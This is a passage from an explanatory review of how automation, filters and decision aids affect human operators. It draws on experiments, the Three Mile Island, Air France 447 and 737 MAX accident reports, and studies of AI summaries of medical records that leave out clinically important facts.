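where W is the stall rate when the aid is wrong, A is the rate when it is right and M is the rate without it. Here the result is 83%. At 70% reliability, pilots with an aid would stall on about 39% of approaches, which is worse than having no aid. The real threshold may be higher still, because pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more and check it less.

Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. Pilots using the status display also did worse than pilots with no aid when the display was wrong.

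The status display showed pilots the aid's estimate of where the ice was, while the command display showed only an instruction. The command display therefore withheld information in addition to automating a different stage, and the missing information may explain some of the extra harm. A pilot who reads "tail ice" can check whether the aircraft is behaving as if it had tail ice, but an instruction to change the flaps gives her less to compare with what she feels.

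The AutoCAMS results fit this explanation. Each more automated aid kept the diagnosis and added to it, and no aid clearly misled more students than the others, though the groups were too small to be conclusive. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires comparing people who see only the assessment with people who see the same assessment and a recommendation.

All the pilots still had some raw data, because the simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe and controls that ice can cause. In a separate survey that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by sight. Pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit, so a status display gives them information they would otherwise lack, whereas a filter would remove information they would otherwise have.

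### Wrong information also misleads people who decide for themselves

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied the reliability of the automation as well as its stage in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*. Their 18 participants chose an enemy target and a friendly unit to attack it. An information aid showed the data relevant to the possible pairings, while three decision aids gave recommendations, ranging from a ranked list of options to a single best choice. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

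People made decisions faster with reliable support than by hand. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong output reduced accuracy more for all three decision aids than for the information aid. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, wrong output from either kind reduced accuracy.

One possible reason is that distrust protects people better against bad recommendations than against bad data. An operator can ignore a recommendation she distrusts and choose for herself, but if she distrusts a list of distances, she still needs the distances and may have to use the list unless she can quickly measure them herself. The participants could check the units' positions on a map, but they were under time pressure.

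*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control and full automation with partial automation, in which a computer located and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, and both reduced tracking errors compared with manual control. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep control of weapon release. This control lets a pilot stop an attack on a wrongly identified target, but it does not help with a target that the computer fails to locate.

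### Four drones and software that fires unless vetoed

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared four levels of support for a person supervising four armed drones. The drones started with a valid plan for destroying 19 targets within 30 minutes, each in its own time window. The plan then changed when new threats appeared, headquarters altered its orders, or a drone had to return to base. Each of the 12 participants used one level of support, so there were only three people per level. Each participant completed two sessions, one with 7 changes and one with 13.

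| Support | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Table | Listed the orders and expected arrival times as text |
| Timeline | Showed the same information as coloured bars |
| Timeline with predictions | Highlighted periods when the operator would probably be overloaded, muted the rest of the timeline and suggested delaying particular attacks |
| Management by exception | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator used a veto offered up to 30 seconds beforehand |

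Each level of support kept the basic information of the levels below it, so the experiment tested added automation without removing data. With few changes to the plan, the level of support made no reliable difference to the overall score. With many changes, the timeline with predictions produced the worst scores, reliably below those for management by exception. Management by exception also had the least total time in which at least one drone was waiting for the operator.

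Predictions of overload were meant to reduce workload, but operators who had them asked headquarters for more delays, which added work at the busiest moments. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain that an overload predicted within the next five minutes was very likely to happen, while one predicted 10 to 15 minutes ahead was much less likely. The display did not show this difference, and busy operators treated all the predictions as equally certain. They tried to fix the whole schedule and neglected what the drones were doing at the time. The software also evaluated each conflict separately, so following its suggestion could create another conflict later.

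The overload predictions alone would count as information automation, but the suggested delays also automated part of the decision. The experiment can't show which of the two caused the harm. Because the harm came largely from distraction, it could have occurred even if every prediction had been correct.

Mitchell and colleagues warn in their summary that management by exception led to more attacks on friendly targets. In the simulation, these were attacks on targets that headquarters had removed from the orders. Headquarters announced each removal with a red message and a sound. Eight such attacks occurred, seven of them in the session with many changes. People using management by exception made more of these errors than people using either timeline, but so did people using the text table. With so few errors, the differences could easily be due to chance.

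Cummings and Mitchell see the errors under management by exception as a sign of automation bias, because operators let the computer fire without checking its targets against the updated orders. This is plausible, but operators with the text table, who had to fire every weapon themselves, also hit cancelled targets. Some of the errors may have happened because busy operators missed a message. Under management by exception, missing the message is enough to cause a wrong attack, since the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

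The finding that management by exception improved awareness of the current situation is also uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues asked participants questions during the missions, but dropped this measure in favor of an observer's ratings because the two disagreed. The journal article by Cummings and Mitchell reports the same significance values, but presents them as results from the questions. The ratings were partly based on missed targets and delays, so software that fired on time could improve them even if the operator understood the situation no better.

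In this experiment, operators sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed them even though the data were visible. These failures caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Experiments with three or nine people per group can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one, so combining them helps. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments to test the idea that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

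Few of the original studies reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used only the order of the results. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by outcome, treating systems as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings:

**τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)**

C is the number of pairs of systems in which the more automated system had the higher outcome, and D is the number in which it had the lower outcome. P is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and Q is the number that differ in outcome. Tau is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

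Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and the most automated one gives better results than the other two, which perform equally well. Then C is 2, D is 0, P is 3 and Q is 2, so tau is 2/√6, or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the most automated aid improved accuracy by 3 percentage points or by 30. The table gives the average tau across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
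|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.242 |

These averages are much better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. A tau of −.337 does not mean that performance falls by a third, or that automation explains a third of the drop. A small experiment that misses a real effect counts as zero, just like a large experiment that finds no effect. In an experiment with two systems, tau can only be −1, 0 or 1.

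The evidence that automation improves routine performance is strong, as only one of the 16 experiments found the opposite. The evidence of harm is weaker. Five of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance found that it fell as automation increased. For situation awareness, five of 11 found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The p-values for the average effects on these two measures were .031 and .049, but they come from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them, to .06 and .10, above the usual cutoff of .05.

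The awareness result also combines different measures. Some experiments asked people what they knew about the system. For others, the meta-analysis treated omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness. But a person can understand the situation and still follow bad advice, as did the AutoCAMS student who correctly reported the contradictory readings.

### The boundary between analysis and action

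Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that supported information analysis with automation that supported action selection. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers concluded that harm is most likely when automation moves from supporting analysis to supporting action selection. They suggest that choosing actions themselves helps people keep track of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them.

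However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Tau was −.816 in the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues and −1 in a 2011 study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. The same three researchers ran both. Tau averages −.337 across all nine experiments that measured return-to-manual performance, but only −.17 without these two.

The two experiments support the boundary, but two results from one research group cannot establish a general law. Both concern what happens when automation stops working, whereas Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues studied what happens when it gives wrong advice. Those three studies are separate evidence for caution about automating decisions and do not contribute to the −.90.

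The meta-analysis tested other possible reasons why some experiments found a larger trade-off. Neither the participants' expertise nor the number of simultaneous tasks seemed to matter. Display design showed no effect either, but the researchers warned that they had too few studies to rule one out.

### Licensed crews in a realistic control room

Most of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the results apply to professionals doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether data on levels of automation can support design decisions in such settings.

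Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. Workload did not fall, and the crews did not get worse at dealing with failures.

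Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. In the failure scenarios, a valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system kept working. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, and a more automated aid may help more, but this does not show how the crew would cope if the aid itself skipped a step or broke down.

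This seems to be their strongest objection, but it also limits what designers can conclude from the lumberjack effect. Plant operators have to deal with broken valves as well as broken software. If more automation makes crews better at handling broken valves but worse at handling broken software, whether it helps overall depends partly on how often each problem occurs.

The reply also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which assessed whether operators knew how important different plant measurements were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the measure may have captured general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state. If so, the rise in awareness is weak evidence against the trade-off.

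Jamieson and Skraaning did not measure routine performance, so their study could not test that half of the prediction. Each group of eight crews worked through the conditions in a different order, and eight may have been too few to detect a moderate effect on how crews handled failures. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved in the task. Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not suffered, but Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight.

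In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The dispute now also covers what should count as an automation failure. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open, which seems right. The crews' results are a good reason not to assume that findings from students apply in a control room, but they do not show that professionals are safe from failures of the automation itself.

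Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) examined effects on workload and trust in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*. The trade-off also appears in general guidance. In its slides, NASA presents it as a lesson about managing failures and adds that transparency can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness. The experiments by Gegoff and colleagues give some reason for caution about transparency, since showing an aid's calculations helped people accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

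### Most of these systems did not hide the raw data

The experiments mostly compared ways of adding help to a task whose data people could still see or look up. They therefore give designers little basis for concluding that a filter, which hides data, is safer than a recommendation simply because it automates information rather than decisions.

| Experiment | What people could check for themselves | What the more automated aid left out |
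|---|---|---|
| Aircraft icing | Shaking of the airframe and controls | The command display did not give the ice's location |
| Command decisions | Positions of units on a map | Some decision aids listed fewer options |
| AutoCAMS | Every reading, after a click | Nothing; it added actions to the diagnosis |
| Four drones | Orders, schedule, map and messages | None of the basic information |

The nuclear crews presumably also kept their usual instruments, since their simulator reproduced a whole control room. None of these comparisons tested information automation that removes items from view. Where researchers found an advantage for information-level automation, it therefore applies to aids that interpret or organise visible data, and it has not been shown for filters.

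None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis compared a system that was highly automated at an early stage with one that was less automated at a later stage. A designer needs this comparison to choose between a strong filter and a modest recommendation.

Choosing between a filter and a recommendation to ignore certain tracks is like choosing between deleting tracks and dimming them. The filter is safer only if the clearer screen prevents more misses than the filter causes by hiding drones the operator would have caught.

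A filter could also weaken a different skill, telling drones from birds, because the operator gets little practice at it when the software does it for most of the tracks. She still chooses every response, so by the researchers' explanation she should stay in practice at choosing actions. If skill fades mainly where the aid takes over, as in AutoCAMS, a breakdown of the filter would leave her to sort hundreds of extra tracks using the skill she has practiced least.

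## Accidents in which operators lacked a measurement

Most of the experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and nobody was in danger. Accident investigations cover trained people doing real work, and often draw on recordings of what their instruments showed and what they did. In the three cases here, the control room or cockpit lacked a measurement that mattered. Designers had not removed it to declutter a screen, but its absence left operators in much the same position as if they had.

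### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year, found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve was shut and did not realise the reactor was losing coolant. The leak continued for more than two hours.

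Because of their mistaken belief, the operators undid something the automation had done correctly. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were sending 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators' training had taught them to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the system under pressure, and not to let the system fill completely. The level seemed too high, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the level is a poor guide when pressure is falling, because water around the fuel can boil and the steam pushes water up into the tank, making it look full even though the reactor is short of water. The operators had not been trained specifically in the dangers of this condition.

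Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

Falling pressure was an important clue, since a sealed system that is filling with water should not lose pressure. More than a year earlier, an engineer at another utility had analysed how a rising water level and falling pressure could occur together, but nobody passed the warning on to the plants. The crew also had to notice the falling pressure in a badly organised control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off scale. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at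 one point jammed.

This crew had too little information about the valve and too many alarms. A good alarm filter might have helped them as much as a better valve light.

The plant had installed the light only a year earlier, after the relief valve had stuck open in a previous incident. The light may have been worse than no light, because it appeared to show the valve's position. Without it, the operators would have had to work out the position from other readings. They might still have got it wrong, but they would have known that they were guessing.

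### Air France 447: a warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Airbus A330's computers measure this angle and use it to trigger a stall warning, but they do not display it to the pilots. Pilots usually judge their margin from a stall by the airspeed. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air-accident investigation agency, the airspeed can make this margin look comfortable. In cruise at 80% of the speed of sound, the A330 is only about 1.5 degrees from the angle that triggers the warning, but the speed display shows a gap of around 40 knots.

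Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that does not prevent a stall. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed.

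Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a synthetic voice began repeating "stall". The warning lasted 54 seconds. The pilot applied full power but kept pulling the nose up, and neither copilot mentioned the warning.

The crew lacked reliable airspeed readings only briefly. The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61 seconds. The other copilot accidentally prolonged the right-hand error by switching that display to a different sensor just as the original one was about to recover. All the speed displays agreed again for nearly 40 of the 54 seconds that the stall warning sounded. But by then the crew had lost track of what the aircraft was doing and, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, getting the data back did not restore their understanding.

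BEA suggests several reasons why the pilot did not respond to the stall warning. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, because it was noisy and shaking and an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning, so he may not have noticed the new sound. Two very short stall warnings at the beginning may also have made the later one seem false. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's control inputs, had disappeared and come back, and the bars now indicated a nose-up input. BEA thought the bars likely influenced him but could not be sure that he followed them.

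The stall warning then stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to work, so the software treats their readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. This filter prevents false warnings, but the designers had not allowed for an aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and its wings at more than 40 degrees to the airflow. At that angle, the measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots.

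| What the pilot did | Measured airspeed | Angle-of-attack data | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled the nose up | Fell below 60 knots | Invalid | Stopped |
| Pushed the nose down | Rose above 60 knots | Valid again, and still at least 35 degrees | Sounded |

Pushing the nose down was the right way to recover. It reduced the angle of attack and brought the measured speed back above the cutoff, so the software treated the angle reading as valid again and restarted the warning because the angle was far too large. To a pilot who did not know about the cutoff, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall. At least twice, the pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

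This reversal probably did not cause the crash, because BEA considered it doubtless already too late to regain control. The crew's best chance had come in the previous minute, when the spoken warning was working properly, but they did not respond to it for 54 seconds. It is therefore hard to know whether an angle-of-attack gauge would have saved them. BEA argued that only a direct readout could let crews quickly identify such a situation, but these pilots might have overlooked a gauge as well.

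Besides lacking a measurement, the crew received no message that the airspeeds were unreliable, although several computers had detected this. Instead, a screen with room for seven lines filled with the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control. One line about the airspeeds might have led the crew to the right procedure faster than extra raw data would have.

### The 737 MAX: a missing alert and a function pilots did not know about

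On the Boeing 737 MAX, the harmful control inputs came from software called MCAS, rather than from people as in the first two cases. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It acted without the pilots' approval, which makes it action-level autonomy, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Wrong readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

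An alert labelled "AOA DISAGREE" should have appeared when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing had not enabled it correctly, and it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which most airlines had not bought. According to the head of Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, the Lion Air pilots also did not know about MCAS, because the flight manual and crew training did not cover it. They therefore had little reason to connect a faulty sensor with a nose that kept going down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), which World of Aviation reproduces, lists both gaps among the contributing factors. KNKT found that the lack of guidance made it harder for crews to respond properly.

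The evidence is strongest that the missing alert hindered maintenance. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew noticed the stabiliser moving without a command, switched off its motor and carried on, adjusting it with a hand wheel. But without the alert they could not report that the sensors disagreed, and KNKT concluded that the technicians could not diagnose the miscalibrated sensor, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. An alert in the aircraft's log would have shown the technicians where to look, although they might not have fixed the fault in time.

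Any claim that the alert would have saved the next crew in the air is conjecture. It would have shown them that the sensors disagreed, but not which one was wrong or that MCAS was using the wrong one. It would also have added to the several messages already in the cockpit. Boeing maintained that the alert was not essential to flying the plane. That may be true of the last flight, but it does not address KNKT's point about the repair.

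The pilots in the Ethiopian crash did not get the disagreement alert either, but Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the aircraft four months earlier. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, therefore called the Ethiopian finding about missing documentation misleading. It also concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor. If so, no earlier repair could have prevented the crash, and the alert could have helped only by changing what the pilots did in the minutes after the vane came off.

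### Similar failures that did not end in disaster

For each type of accident, investigators knew of at least one earlier event in which a similar failure did much less harm.

| Accident | What the operators lacked | What happened in the similar event |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The true position of the relief valve | The same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, and a backup valve was shut after about 20 minutes |
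| Air France 447 | Airspeed for about a minute, and angle of attack throughout | Thirteen other flights lost reliable airspeeds, one for 3 minutes 20 seconds, and none lost control |
| Lion Air 610 | The alert and any knowledge of MCAS | The crew of the previous flight switched off the stabiliser motor and flew on |

The missing data alone were therefore not enough to cause a disaster. But these events are not fair comparisons, because they differed in other ways too. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and its operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. They may have avoided a disaster through luck rather than better information. Before the 1979 accident, an engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have exposed the core and damaged fuel.

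The 13 flights are a better comparison because they also involved Airbus A330s or closely related A340s in cruise. None of the crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the investigators counted nine stall warnings. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their cruising altitude, whereas Air France 447 climbed 3,000 feet. BEA also simulated roughly the first 50 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that, without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. These findings suggest that the accident differed from the other flights more in how hard the pilot pulled on the controls than in how much data the crew had lost.

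One loss of control and 13 safe flights do not mean the risk was 1 in 14, because BEA could study only events with good enough records, and nobody knows how many others crews failed to report. BEA left out a 2003 flight because it had no account from the crew. On that flight, iced probes led both pilots to pull up, the nose reached 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

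### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigations start from a bad outcome, so their reports cannot describe the errors that a decluttered display prevented. If such a display prevented ten accidents and caused one, investigators would report only on the one it caused. Some reports do describe harm from clutter, as the Three Mile Island report does in discussing the plant's alarms.

Accidents are good evidence of the loss L in the formula S > pL, but they provide almost no evidence of the effort saved every day (S) and little of how often somebody needs the missing item (p). Analysts can sometimes estimate the underlying risk by other methods. For example, a 1974 study analysed small leaks of the kind that later occurred at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within the more than 400 reactor-years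 that US plants had already run.

Investigators can determine what a machine would have done more reliably than what a person would have done. They can calculate how much water the pumps would have supplied or how an aircraft would have flown without a pilot's inputs, but they cannot rerun the accident with the same crew and one more gauge. Investigators also know which reading mattered, while the operators at Three Mile Island had to find it among the alarms. A clue that looks obvious in a report may therefore have been easy to miss at the time.

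Investigators do not always agree on what the recordings mean. AirInsight reports that the Ethiopian investigators thought the sensor failed because its heating failed, most likely from an electrical problem, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck it. The NTSB's proposed cause of the accident also included the crew's inadequate management of trim and thrust. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) left out the pilots' performance, which some people involved in the investigation thought had played an even greater role than the design. How much the missing alert mattered depends partly on which of these accounts is right.

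### Where accidents and experiments agree

The accidents support the laboratory finding that people can act on a wrong belief even with contradictory data in front of them, as many of the misled AutoCAMS students did. The Three Mile Island operators had falling pressure as a clue for two hours. Because the students made the same kind of error, it is less likely that the crew were unusually careless. The accident also makes it less likely that the students erred only because nothing was at stake.

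The flight director's possible influence is also consistent with the icing experiment, in which wrong instructions did the most harm. The copilots had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude, so their difficulties would be expected from the return-to-manual findings.

An early wrong diagnosis by the automation made the AutoCAMS students better at catching a later one. On Air France 447, however, two brief warnings at the start may have led the pilots to dismiss a later warning that was correct. Both groups may have learned to distrust the automation. This helped the students because they could check the diagnosis against other readings, but the pilots had no angle-of-attack display to check the warning against.

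The Navy experiments and the Air France accident differ most clearly in how quickly people acted. Naval officers who lost their data links waited too long before launching fighters, while the Air France pilot reacted within seconds when waiting would have been better. An officer can hope that the next report will resolve the uncertainty, but a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected while the aircraft is rolling has to take the controls. Missing data may therefore make people slower to act when doing nothing feels safe and quicker to act when it doesn't, though nobody has tested this directly.

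The accidents are also consistent with the target-hunting game, in which players did no better with nine reports than with one. Those reports all described the same target, and most were redundant, whereas no other instrument showed the valve's position directly. The experiments mostly measured the average effect of losing routine data. The accidents show what can happen when people lack one particular reading on a rare occasion.

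### What regulators and manufacturers changed

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to give control room operators a measurement they had lacked, the position of relief and safety valves, according to its *Task II.D*. The NRC also called for instruments that would show operators early when they needed to act. Its *Task I.D* covers changes that help operators find the measurements that matter, including reviews of control room design and a console that displays the plant's most important safety measurements together.

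The changes after Air France 447 dealt mainly with the probes and training. Air France replaced its probes and added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight in the degraded control mode, and the approach to a stall. The European regulator banned one type of probe from the A330 and A340. BEA had also recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and that they review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. BEA's 2012 list of completed changes included neither.

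Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a wrong reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also updated its manuals and training. The software now checks for the disagreement that the alert should have reported to the crew, so one faulty sensor should no longer cause MCAS to push the nose down, even if the pilots never learn of the disagreement.

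## AI tools that select or summarise what a person sees

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can summarise material that a person would otherwise have to read. Hospitals use them for patient records, for instance through a tool in Epic's record software. A doctor who reads only the summary is in much the same position as an air-defence operator who sees the word "hostile" without the speed, course and IFF reply, except that the summary replaces hundreds of sentences.

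Any useful summary leaves out most of the record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 hospital stays, which averaged about 580 sentences of notes each. The doctors' summaries directly stated the content of 6% of those sentences and indirectly reflected another 31%. In these studies, an omission therefore means a missing fact that matters clinically, and somebody has to judge which facts those are.

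### How often summaries omit something important

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, had ten doctors test Epic's tool on recent patient records in 2024. The doctors commented on 147 summaries. They praised many of the summaries but reported missing information 46 times and false information 5 times. One summary omitted a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, which was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

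That tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, and 27 comments were about this limit. Newer models can read far longer records. But the transplant work-up was in a note that the model had received, so a larger limit might not have prevented the omission.

Other studies also found omissions. TechTarget reports that in a ten-week pilot at Stanford, an AI tool wrote 1,274 daily summaries of hospital stays, and doctors used its text in 57% of discharge documents. Stanford University (2026) reports the doctors' feedback on 100 of the summaries. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), reviewers compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original notes.

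| Study | Summaries | Omissions | Invented or unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Stanford University | 100 | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries (and inaccuracies in 20%) |
| Emergency department summaries | 100 | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |

The emergency department study found far more invented statements than the others, partly because the researchers had blacked out some of the text in the notes. In 15 cases, GPT-4 made up something to fill the gap.

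Doctors can only report the omissions they notice. To search more systematically, Lin and colleagues trained software on doctors' past summaries to predict which sentences a doctor would include, then had it flag the highest-ranked sentences that an AI summary did not cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed.

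That figure would be lower if both clinicians had to agree, but it could have been higher if they had reviewed more than ten sentences. It is far higher than the figure from the doctors at Stanford, who reported omissions in only a quarter of summaries. The tools and standards differed, but some of the gap is probably due to omissions that busy doctors did not notice.

### Why a missing fact is hard to check

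Omissions from a summary are harder to check for than false statements. If a summary describes the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, the doctor can look up the cardiologist's note and see that the cardiologist recorded it as severe. If the summary leaves out the valve, she would have to search the whole record to discover that something important was missing, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

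Links from an AI summary to its sources let readers check for false statements but not for omissions, because an omitted fact has no link. At the hospital group NYU Langone, senior doctors found more inaccuracies in notes that began as AI drafts than in other notes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, the group responded by linking every fact in an AI summary to the original note.

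A doctor who has treated a patient for a week may notice from memory that the summary has left something out. A doctor meeting the patient for the first time can notice the omission only if something else in the summary looks odd, such as a drug listed without a condition that explains it.

AI checkers also struggle to detect omissions, even when they can read the source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested checkers on notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a version with one fact removed, added or altered. A checker read the consultation transcript and scored each note. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always scoring the flawed note lower, eight checker designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones.

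Having the checker list the facts established in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped it find omissions, whereas rewording its instructions did not make it useful for this. Listing the facts replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a specific check for each fact. The more sensitive version caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the intact ones.

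A note that passes such a check is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. Suppose 250 of 1,000 notes have an important omission and the checker performs as well as it did on the benchmark. It would flag about 92 of the 250 and miss 158, and it would pass about 703 of the 750 complete notes. A note that passed would have an 18% chance of an important omission (158 out of 861), compared with 25% before the check.

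It is less clear that people find omissions harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft notes from conversations, says omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. But Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

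### Flagging what the summary left out

Software can try to restore facts missing from an AI summary by pointing to them in the source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARE* with three clinicians, who each reviewed 25 AI summaries with the source text in view, marking omissions and editing the summaries. In a random half of the reviews, the software also highlighted source sentences that it rated important and probably missing from the summary.

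| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without flags, the clinicians found only half of the omissions, even though they had the source and knew to look for missing facts. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%. Putting the full record next to a summary may therefore help much less than designers hope.

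The 79% figure may overstate how useful the flags were, because it counts an omission as covered whenever the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians themselves marked only about half of the flagged sentences. The rise in what they marked, from 50.4% to 60.3%, could be due to chance. Their editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags, so the flags did not make the final summaries more complete.

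The clinicians had some reason to ignore flags, because only 18% of flagged sentences were real omissions according to the study's reference labels. The clinicians' own markings were no more accurate, at 15%, which suggests that people disagree about what a summary should include. These results are preliminary because all three clinicians co-wrote the study and an AI model produced the reference labels.

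Bedi and colleagues also calculated how much text the software would have to flag to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average, with 95% confidence. On a set of long hospital records, it had to flag 236 of 359 sentences per record, so it would return about two-thirds of the text that the summary was meant to replace.

### Whole scans and whole logs

Triage software for medical scans can remove more than a summary does, since a summary still gives its reader something to examine. If a hospital allows the software to clear the scans it rates normal, no radiologist looks at them, so radiologists cannot report the software's misses. The hospital would learn of a miss only if the patient came back with symptoms or somebody reread the scan.

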